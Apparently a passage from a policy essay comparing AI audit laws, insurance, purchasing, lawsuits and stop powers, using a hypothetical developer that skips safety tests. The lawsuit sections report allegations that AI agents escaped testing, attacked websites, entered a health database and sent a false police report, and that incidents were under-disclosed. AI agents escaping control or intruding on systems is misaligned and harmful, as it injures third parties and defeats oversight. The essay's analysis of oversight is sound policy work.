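The Act doesn't specify how to count violations. If Pellworth saved $200 million by skipping the tests on five models, a court might treat that as one violation and fine Pellworth at most $1 million. If the court counted five violations and treated the last four as repeat violations, the maximum fine would be $1 million + 4 × $3 million = $13 million.

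### California's rules for auditors

In September 2026, California enacted two laws about AI auditors, but neither requires a developer to hire one. The text in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) explicitly bars interpreting the law as requiring an audit.

California's SB 813 creates an official designation, independent verification organization (IVO), for auditors with proven expertise in assessing AI risks. By January 1, 2028, the state's Government Operations Agency must publish criteria for choosing IVOs and procedures for suspending or removing them. The agency must consult working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. An IVO may charge the company it assesses a normal market fee, but the fee can't depend on the result. Each year, the IVO must report to the state on its methods and any changes in its funding that affect its independence.

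California also had to decide how much an audit should help a company in court. An early draft of SB 813 would have given developers a defence against claims for injury or property damage if an approved body had certified the model. A later draft instead presumed that the developer had taken reasonable care, which the victim could try to rebut. Under the final law, an audit that followed the state's standards is relevant evidence but does not settle the case. The final law seems much safer than the early draft, which would have made a lenient auditor extremely valuable to Pellworth.

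The companion law creates a public registry of AI auditors. From January 1, 2029, nobody may sell or carry out a covered AI audit in California without registering, according to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). Anyone can report a registered auditor for misconduct, and the agency can investigate, remove the auditor from the registry and refer the case to the attorney general. Accountants are exempt from some of these rules because California's accountancy board already regulates them.

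Under AB 1405, auditors may not have interests or relationships that would reasonably be expected to impair their independence, and they may not negotiate for a job with the company during the audit. An earlier draft would have made auditors wait 12 months before taking such a job, and barred them from auditing anyone who had employed them in the previous 12 months. Legislators dropped both waiting periods, so an auditor could ask the company for a job as soon as the audit ends.

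The registry also won't cover everyone who evaluates AI. SB 813 defines a covered audit as one that checks the internal controls, processes or systems a company needs "for compliance with state law". A test of whether a model can help make a virus probably falls outside that definition. The definition may also exclude audits that a California firm sells under the Illinois Act, because it is unclear whether "state law" includes the law of another state.

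California's frontier AI law, SB 53, has been in force since January 2026 and applies to companies above the same thresholds as in Illinois. It requires them to publish a safety framework and describe how they use outside evaluators, but it doesn't require anyone to check that description. The maximum fine is $1 million, with no increase for repeat violations.

The Illinois and California laws would work better together. Illinois requires audits but does not approve auditors. It could accept only auditors designated by California, which will approve auditors though it does not require audits. But the Illinois audit requirement starts on the day California's criteria are due, and a year before the registry, so the first auditors will have to start without either.

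### New York and Virginia

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, does not require audits, so no outsider is responsible for checking whether a company has broken the law. It is otherwise similar to the other two laws in most respects, although Levi and colleagues note that it covers only models that cost more than $100 million in computing power and sets the threshold for a catastrophe at 100 people instead of 50. Its fines are the same as those in Illinois.

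A new Virginia law, SB 384, directs state officials to study whether a system of independent verification organizations would be feasible and what effect it would have.

### The European Union

Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) classes parts of the EU's AI Act, along with the California and New York laws, as rules under which developers mostly assess and disclose their own risks. The Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to test them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents, but it does not require a yearly outside audit. As adopted in 2024, it presumes that a model is in this category if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold.

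The code of practice that developers can sign to show compliance goes further and calls for independent outside evaluators. It makes exceptions for models similar to ones already shown to be safe and for companies that search for a qualified evaluator but can't find one.

The European Commission has stronger powers. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and ask for access to the source code. It can also require a developer to restrict a model or withdraw it from the market. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, so a company with a turnover of €10 billion could be fined up to €300 million.

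These powers resemble an inspection more than an audit. The Commission pays the experts it appoints, so they have less reason to please the developer. But the Commission has to decide to examine a model, whereas an annual audit happens even when nobody suspects a problem.

Together with the Digital Services Act, this means OpenAI must have a yearly audit of ChatGPT as a search engine but not of the models behind it.

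### The FRONTIER Act

In Congress, Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan have proposed national audit rules in the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925. The bill is part of the Great American AI Act, a longer draft they released in June, according to the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*.

The bill has not become law. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) shows that it was introduced on July 23, 2026, and referred to two House committees. On September 17, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that no AI bill had yet reached the House floor.

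The *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) would create two levels of checks, based on a company's revenue and AI spending over the previous three years.

| | Large developer | Very large developer |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue over three years | More than $50 million | More than $5 billion |
| AI spending over three years | At least $1 billion | At least $10 billion |
| Outside check | A yearly audit of whether it follows its own framework | The same audit, plus continuing assessment by a licensed IVO |
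| Question for the outsider | Did the company keep its promises? | Are its safeguards good enough? |
| First due | One year after the bill becomes law | One year after the government licenses an IVO with room for a client |

Because the bill uses spending as a criterion, it would cover the start-up that the Illinois law leaves out. The government could raise the bill's thresholds by regulation but not lower them. If better methods made it possible to train a dangerous model with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, Congress would have to amend the law to cover that model.

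The yearly audit requirement copies much of the Illinois text, including the rules on fees and financial interests, but it would also give the auditor a right to access personnel and systems. Whenever a company redacted a published report, it would have to send the full version to a new federal official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. The company could still hide Pellworth's dates from the public, but the official would see them.

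IVOs would report at least every six months, to the company and the Under Secretary at the same time, so the company couldn't negotiate changes before the government saw the findings. Companies would choose their own IVO, but only from IVOs licensed by the government. An IVO would have to prove its independence from the AI industry to get a licence.

The IVO could also lose its licence if a model it had verified turned out to have inadequate safeguards, unless it had reported the problem and recommended a fix that the company failed to make. This would give the IVO a strong reason to report problems. But it might report every conceivable weakness to protect itself, which would make it hard for the government to find the serious ones.

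The bill's definition of adequate safeguards is more doubtful, because it depends on whether a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Suppose Pellworth's model brings benefits worth $2 billion, and a catastrophe would cost $500 billion. If Pellworth's tests cut the chance of catastrophe from 3 in 1,000 to 2 in 1,000, they cut the expected harm from $1.5 billion to $1 billion. The model passes with or without the tests, even though they cost $40 million and prevent $500 million of expected harm. A better definition would also require the company to have taken every precaution worth its cost. The Under Secretary could perhaps add this when setting minimum requirements for assessments.

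Breaking the audit and reporting rules could cost up to $1 million per violation, and each day would count as a new violation. If a court treated an untested model as a continuing breach and imposed the maximum, after 40 days Pellworth would lose the $40 million it had saved. In Illinois the fine would still be $1 million or $3 million.

An IVO that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to refer it to the Secretary of Commerce, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). The Secretary could then suspend or restrict the model for up to 45 days under a provisional order, or up to 90 days under a final order, which could be renewed. Disobeying either order could cost $10 million per violation per day.

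### Who would set the standards

OpenAI supports the FRONTIER Act's audit provision. Its support may be sincere, and it also fits the company's interests, because Illinois will require audits from 2028 anyway and one national audit would be simpler than several state ones.

In a letter, a coalition called for the government to set the standards that auditors apply. Under the bill, each organisation that wants a licence proposes its own tests, measures and methods, and the Under Secretary decides whether they are adequate. One IVO might allow a model ten attempts at breaking into a computer and another only one. If the Under Secretary approved both plans, Pellworth could hire the second IVO, whose test is easier to pass.

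Common standards would make this harder, but officials may be slow to update them, and a company could prepare for a test that it knows every auditor will use. The government could set the minimum effort, such as how many attempts a model gets, and let auditors add their own tests. The bill already lets the Under Secretary set minimum requirements, and much depends on how demanding those requirements are.

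### The dispute over state laws

The FRONTIER Act would stop states from imposing new obligations on developers concerning frontier AI transparency, audits or incident reports. Despite the word "new", this clause seems meant to cover existing laws too, because the sponsors' summary names SB 53, the RAISE Act and the Illinois Act as the kind of law it targets. California's SB 813 could well survive, because it imposes no duties on developers.

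The June draft proposed overriding state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). A safety group objected that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) concluded that the draft's wording could override several state laws, including all three on frontier developers. The summary of the July bill gives no time limit for the override.

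One national rule makes sense for a product that people use in every state. Developers would write one set of reports, and auditors, who are scarce, could spend less time repeating each other's work. The bill is also stronger than the Illinois Act on access, redactions and daily fines. State attorneys general could still take part in enforcement by opting in to receive incident reports and bring cases themselves.

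States have acted while Congress has not. When California's governor signed SB 813, its author, state senator Jerry McNerney, called the federal government "unable or unwilling" to lead on assessing AI's risks (Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney's *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*). Under the federal proposal, a state that thought the federal rules too weak could no longer add its own audit requirement. An Under Secretary appointed by the Secretary of Commerce would decide how strict the whole system was.

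The timing could also leave a gap between state and federal audits. Suppose Congress passed the bill in December 2027 and the override took effect at once. The Illinois audits due to begin the next month would no longer be required, and no federal audit would be due until December 2028. Congress could avoid this by keeping each state duty in force until the federal one replaces it.

Section 17 of the Illinois Act offers a gentler solution. A company complies with the Act if it declares that it will follow an equivalent federal law and then does so. The federal law must require audits at least as strict as those in Illinois. Breaking the federal law counts as breaking the Illinois one, so the state can still act, while companies avoid most of the duplication.

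### The White House accord

The earliest deadline comes from a voluntary White House agreement, under which six companies are to hire auditors by December 31, 2026. Illinois's audit requirement begins a year later.

The accord sets a deadline for signing a contract with an auditor but not for finishing the audit. A company could therefore meet the deadline by signing on December 31, before the audit begins. Because the accord is voluntary, it carries no statutory fine for a company that doesn't hire an auditor.

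The accord could still be useful because an auditor that starts in January 2027 would have a year to learn how a frontier developer keeps its records before the first compulsory audits. The company would also discover which records it lacks. The accord would be more convincing if each company named its auditor, the questions the auditor will answer and a date for publishing the results.

### How the rules compare

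| Rule | Must developers have an outside audit? | Dates | Maximum fine for developers | Who oversees the auditors? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois Act | Yes, every year | From January 1, 2028 | $1 million, then $3 million | Nobody |
| California: SB 53, SB 813 and AB 1405 | No | SB 53 in force; IVO criteria due by January 2028, registry by January 2029 | $1 million under SB 53 | A state agency |
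| New York's RAISE Act | No | From January 1, 2027 | $1 million, then $3 million | Nobody |
| Virginia's SB 384 | No; officials study the idea | Enacted in 2026 | None | Nobody yet |
| EU AI Act | No, but the Commission can evaluate models | Fines possible from August 2026 | €15 million or 3% of turnover, whichever is higher | The Commission, for experts it appoints |
| FRONTIER Act (a bill) | Yes, every year; also continuing assessment of the largest | One year after enactment at the earliest | $1 million per violation per day; $10 million for disobeying an emergency order | The Under Secretary, for IVOs only |
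| White House accord | Six companies agreed to hire auditors | Hire by December 31, 2026 | None | Nobody |

No American law requires an audit report on a frontier developer before 2028, and the first report could come out later. Illinois requires companies to hire an auditor annually and to publish the report within 30 days of receiving it, but it sets no deadline for the auditor to finish. A company that hired an auditor in late 2028 and received the report in the summer of 2029 might not have broken any rule.

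A yearly audit can also come too late. Pellworth could train a model in February, let its staff use it in March and replace it in October, all before the auditor arrived. Neither the Illinois Act nor the yearly audit in the FRONTIER Act requires an auditor to sign off before a company uses or releases a model. The continuing assessments in the FRONTIER Act come closer to solving this problem, but they would cover only the largest companies. They also couldn't start until the government had licensed an IVO, and the bill sets no deadline for licensing one.

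None of these rules requires anyone to repeat a sample of the auditors' work, as the engineers did in Gujarat. California's agency can respond to complaints, but a company with a lenient auditor has no reason to complain, and the public sees only what the company publishes. The FRONTIER Act would require Congress's investigators to report every year on whether IVOs were independent of the industry, but an auditor can be independent and still do poor work.

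Illinois could fix this fairly cheaply. It already charges large developers a fee that splits the cost of running the Act among them. If legislators added rechecks to the agency's duties, the same fee could pay a few inspectors to recheck some audits each year by reading the full reports and the evidence behind them. Legislators would also have to change two other rules so that inspectors could see unredacted reports and auditors could keep their notes.

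## Consequences other than fines

Pellworth can pay the maximum fine in Illinois and still profit from skipping its tests. But insurers, customers, victims' lawyers and regulators can also use an audit report, and some of them can cost Pellworth much more than the fine. Companies rarely lose customers for harming strangers, so the report matters most to people who have another reason to act on it.

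### Insurance

An insurer that covers Pellworth's liability loses money if Pellworth causes an accident, but it usually can't see how careful Pellworth is. Suppose Pellworth applies for $1 billion of cover, and the insurer demands the unredacted audit report first. The insurer learns from the report that the tests were done two weeks late, and either raises the premium or refuses cover until Pellworth changes its controls.

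The Institute for Law & AI argues that insurers act as private regulators out of self-interest. Reducing risks lets them offer cheaper policies and win customers, and after selling a policy, they gain from every accident they help prevent. Cyber insurance already works somewhat like this. Applicants fill in a long questionnaire about their security and pay less if their safeguards are good, according to *Why insurance companies should encourage solid AI risk management*.

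Many American insurers are considering whether to cover AI risks at all. Older liability policies did not mention AI, so they covered losses from it by default, which lawyers call "silent AI" (Lyons (2026), in *Arising Out of AI?*). In January 2026, ISO, which drafts the standard forms most American general liability insurers build on, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI. The broadest removes cover for bodily injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury", which includes defamation. A narrower one removes cover only for personal and advertising injury, and a third removes cover for bodily injury and property damage under policies for products and completed work.

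By July, insurers were increasingly asking state regulators for permission to use these exclusions, but nobody yet knew how widely insurers would apply them (Jergler 2026, *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent*). Some insurers have written their own exclusions. AI Central's *The coverage gap* reports that WR Berkley proposed to exclude claims tied to "any actual or alleged use" of AI, and that AIG asked for permission to use exclusions but said it had no immediate plans to do so. Some British insurers, by contrast, now state explicitly that their policies cover AI (Law360, *UK Carriers Tackle 'Silent AI' In Policy Updates*).

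A blanket exclusion gives Pellworth no reason to be careful, because it loses its cover whether or not it ran the tests. An insurer that makes a good audit a condition of cover does give it a reason. The AI Underwriting Company (AIUC) has raised $40 million for an insurance-backed security and reliability standard for AI agents (Neely (2026), in *AIUC $40m*). AIUC should have to pay more claims if its standard is too lax, so it has a reason to be strict that an auditor hired by Pellworth lacks. AIUC also donated to AVERI, the institute Miles Brundage founded to promote audits of frontier AI. Brundage says AIUC values auditing as a way to check compliance with its standards (Kahn (2026), in *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits*).

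A higher premium probably wouldn't deter Pellworth, though. If skipping the tests adds a 1-in-1,000 chance of a disaster that uses up the whole $1 billion of cover, the insurer's expected cost rises by $1 million. Pellworth would pay about $1 million more in premiums but save the $40 million that the tests cost. The insurer would have to provide $40 billion of cover for the premium to rise by that much. Refusing cover is a stronger threat, but only if Pellworth needs insurance to win contracts or satisfy the law.

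### Why insurers cannot cover a catastrophe

Insurance works best when losses are independent. Suppose an insurer covers 100 companies, each with a 1% chance of losing $10 million in a given year. It expects to pay $10 million a year, and the chance of paying more than $50 million is below 1 in 1,000. If all 100 companies rely on the same AI model, however, one fault could cause losses at all of them at once. The insurer would still pay $10 million a year on average, but it would pay nothing in most years and $1 billion in a bad one.

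In a smaller example from Lyons, a badly adjusted AI camera on a production line approves an entire defective batch and causes thousands of identical claims. Insurers also have little history to estimate the frequency of such failures from.

A disaster at Pellworth could cost other people $500 billion. AllMind puts terrorism losses after September 11, 2001 at about $32.5 billion, and worldwide losses from NotPetya, a 2017 cyberattack, at about $10 billion. No insurer would promise to pay Pellworth's victims anything close to $500 billion, and an insurer whose policy has a $1 billion limit has no financial reason to care about the other $499 billion.

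Requiring companies to share each other's losses is a partial solution. American nuclear reactor operators buy private insurance up to a limit and share the cost of a larger accident, up to a cap. If AI developers had to share losses this way, each would have a reason to want strict audits of the others. But the pooled money would still be much too little for the worst disasters.

### Purchasing

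A customer can refuse to buy from Pellworth until it sees a satisfactory audit. Suppose a deal with a health service would bring Pellworth $60 million in profit, and the health service would cancel it if an audit exposed the skipped tests. Skipping the tests saves Pellworth $40 million, so the risk of losing the deal would make skipping them unprofitable if the audit had more than a two-thirds chance of exposing the omission.

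Buyers already demand outside security checks. Many companies ask software suppliers for a SOC 2 report, and FedRAMP, the US government's approval programme for cloud services, has long relied on independent assessors. These checks could expose weak security at Pellworth, but they wouldn't show whether the company tested a model for dangerous capabilities before staff used the model.

As the relevant rules take effect, the EU's AI Act will also require a "conformity assessment" before anyone sells a system for certain high-risk uses, such as deciding who gets a loan or social benefits. For many of these uses, the Act lets the provider assess its own system, although Kahn describes the assessment as external.

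Brundage and colleagues want governments to make frontier audits a condition of public purchasing, with the strongest requirements in fields such as health and defence. They also want governments to buy from frontier developers only if they have explicit insurance for AI risks. If a government required both, Pellworth could lose its public contracts because an insurer refused to cover it.

A private buyer will mostly ask about its own risks. A bank wants to know whether Pellworth's model will leak its customers' data, and has much less reason to ask whether a criminal could use the model against a hospital. A government has reason to ask both questions because it represents the people in the hospital too. But a government may waive its conditions if Pellworth has the best model and its rivals are no better audited. A customer also has little influence over a model that Pellworth never intends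 to sell.

### Lawsuits and what the company knew

Suppose an auditor reports in March that nobody is monitoring the unattended models of Pellworth, an AI company, overnight, and in June one of those models breaks into another firm's computers. If the victims sue for negligence, Pellworth can hardly argue that it did not know about the gap. The dispute would then be about why managers did nothing for three months rather than what they might have foreseen.

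In a lawsuit over ChatGPT, Florida accuses OpenAI of suppressing internal safety warnings, according to the Florida Attorney General's *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*. The state would find that easier to prove if an outsider had recorded the warnings at the time.

On November 16, 2026, California sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in. Attorney General Rob Bonta argues in the *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight. He alleges that OpenAI ignored or missed signs in the preceding weeks that its agents had escaped, and that it broke its own internal policies. These included the promise of continuous monitoring in its Preparedness Framework, according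 to Headwaters Wire's *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (2026).

Bonta also alleges that OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents (Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026)). The complaint accuses the company of answering subpoenas with little more than public material and redacted messages.

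OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri replied that the lawsuit seems to single out the company for a problem every major AI lab has identified. He said OpenAI had made "an extensive and transparent effort" to deal with the problem, including publishing technical and independent reports and strengthening its safeguards, and would keep working with Bonta's office (Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). No court has yet ruled on the allegations.

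Both sides can use outside investigations. The complaint's figures match METR's (about 1,200 agents on the message board and 700 in the attack), and OpenAI cites independent reports as evidence of its openness.

California wants penalties of $2,500 per violation from each of two defendants, OpenAI's foundation and its business. If a court counted 80 violations, one for each loss of control, the total would be $400,000. If it counted each of the roughly 17,600 actions the agents took in the attack, the total would be about $88 million. The state also wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from the alleged violations, which could matter more than the penalties.

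The suit relies partly on the law of public nuisance, which protects rights that the whole community shares. Bonta argues that people who use internet-connected computers shouldn't have to pay to protect themselves from AI companies' unsafe experiments. If the court accepts this, the state can act for people who have no contract with OpenAI and may not know that its agents attacked them. California sued only four months after the break-in, but the case could take years. OpenAI learned of the attack because Hugging Face noticed it, so an intrusion that was harder to detect might never have reached a court.

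### Should an audit protect the company in court?

If an unfavorable report can help victims win lawsuits, Pellworth has a reason to avoid audits or hire an auditor who writes vaguely. One response is to protect audited companies from such suits, as an early version of California's SB 813 would have done for developers of certified models.

Suppose again that Pellworth is worth $20 billion, and that its tests cut the chance of a $500 billion disaster from 3 in 1,000 to 2 in 1,000. Without a shield, Pellworth has to pay whenever it causes the disaster, but with one it pays nothing if it has a certificate. The table leaves out the auditor's fee.

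| Situation | Expected cost to Pellworth, including tests | Expected loss that victims bear themselves |
|---|---|---|
| No shield, no tests | $60 million | $1.44 billion |
| No shield, tests | $80 million | $0.96 billion |
| Shield, strict auditor, tests | $40 million | $1.00 billion |
| Shield, lenient auditor, no tests | Almost nothing | $1.50 billion |

Pellworth does better by skipping the tests if it has no shield, but by running them if it has a shield and a strict auditor. The victims' expected loss then falls from $1.44 billion to $1 billion, even though they can no longer claim compensation, which is a strong argument for a shield. But if the auditor will certify Pellworth without the tests, the victims have neither the protection of the tests nor compensation.

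The shield is also worth only as much as the liability it removes. If there is only a 1-in-10 chance that anyone could trace the disaster to Pellworth, the company's expected cost without tests or a shield falls from $60 million to $6 million, and it won't spend $40 million on tests to avoid a $6 million cost. The shield therefore gives companies little incentive to test for the hidden harms that audits are supposed to deter. The shield could also undermine insurance, because an insurer has little reason to check the safety of a company that nobody can successfully sue.

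As enacted, SB 813 instead treats an audit that follows the state's standards as relevant evidence. Under a negligence rule, this could give Pellworth almost as strong a reason to test as the shield would, since a careful company would owe nothing. But victims could still show that the auditor was lenient or that Pellworth became careless after the audit. Brundage and colleagues favour narrow legal protection for good-faith safety research and auditing, provided it doesn't leave a gap in liability. Protecting an auditor who tests a model in good faith seems much safer than protecting the company that built it.

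### The power to stop

A regulator or board that can stop Pellworth from releasing a model can act before anyone is harmed. A delay can also impose a large, immediate cost. If the model would earn $3 million in profit a day, a 45-day delay would cost Pellworth $135 million, more than three times what it saved by skipping the tests.

The European Commission can already require a developer to restrict a model or withdraw it from the market. In the United States, the FRONTIER Act would give the Secretary of Commerce a similar emergency power, but Congress has not passed it. American courts can order a company to stop unlawful conduct. California is seeking such an order, among other things, in its case against OpenAI.

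The Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) asks a court to use this power against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX. The fund and three other nonprofits filed it four days before California sued. Its examples include AI agents that gained unauthorised access to an Australian government health database and sent a false report to Philadelphia's police. An order against all five companies would remove the excuse that a careful developer only helps its rivals by stopping. But the court would have to decide which practices to forbid, and it would learn little about the other companies from an audit report on one.

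Inside a company, the board can act faster. When Bonta approved OpenAI's restructuring in 2025, the company signed a binding agreement that requires an internal committee to review each model's safety and security (Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026)). OpenAI had said in 2024 that its safety committee could delay a release. The weak point of these internal checks is independence. A coalition asked Bonta, in a letter published by the Economic Security Project, to evaluate whether the OpenAI Foundation's governance guards against conflicts of interest and provides independent oversight of the nonprofit's assets. Directors who worry about market share may hesitate to hold back a model, even if an auditor advises it.

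For now, developers make most decisions to stop. OpenAI announced a pause in training its most capable models on September 25, 2026, and ended it on October 1, according to the complaint that Headwaters Wire summarises. A voluntary pause can begin within hours, but the company also decides when it is safe to resume.

A regulator that can halt the use of a model needs a rule for acting on weak evidence. In the earlier example of a test for hidden objectives, about three harmless models failed for every one that had such an objective. Banning every flagged model would do a lot of unnecessary damage, but the regulator might act too late if it waited for certainty. A short suspension while a second auditor checks the finding is a reasonable compromise. It should also cover internal use, because Pellworth could otherwise respond to a delayed release by giving its own staff more time with the model.

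### Which route reaches strangers?

| Route | How fast is it? | Which harms does it reach? | Does it work when the victims are strangers? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insurance | Usually at the next renewal | Those the company would have to pay for, up to the policy's limit | Only if they could sue successfully |
| Purchasing | Before the customer signs | Mostly those that affect the buyer | Rarely, unless the buyer is a government |
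| Lawsuits | Months to file, often years to finish | Those that someone can trace and prove | Yes, but compensation can't exceed what the company and its insurers can pay |
| Power to stop | Hours to weeks, once someone with the power has the finding | Potentially all, including those from internal use | Yes, if whoever holds the power is willing to use it |

Insurance and purchasing are most useful for routine problems such as weak security, where the insurer or customer expects to lose money too. They are least useful for a catastrophe caused by a model that Pellworth uses only internally. No customer buys that model, the insurer's loss stops at the policy limit, and a lawsuit would come after the disaster. To prevent it, someone with the authority to suspend the model would have to see the auditor's finding while Pellworth's staff were still using the model.
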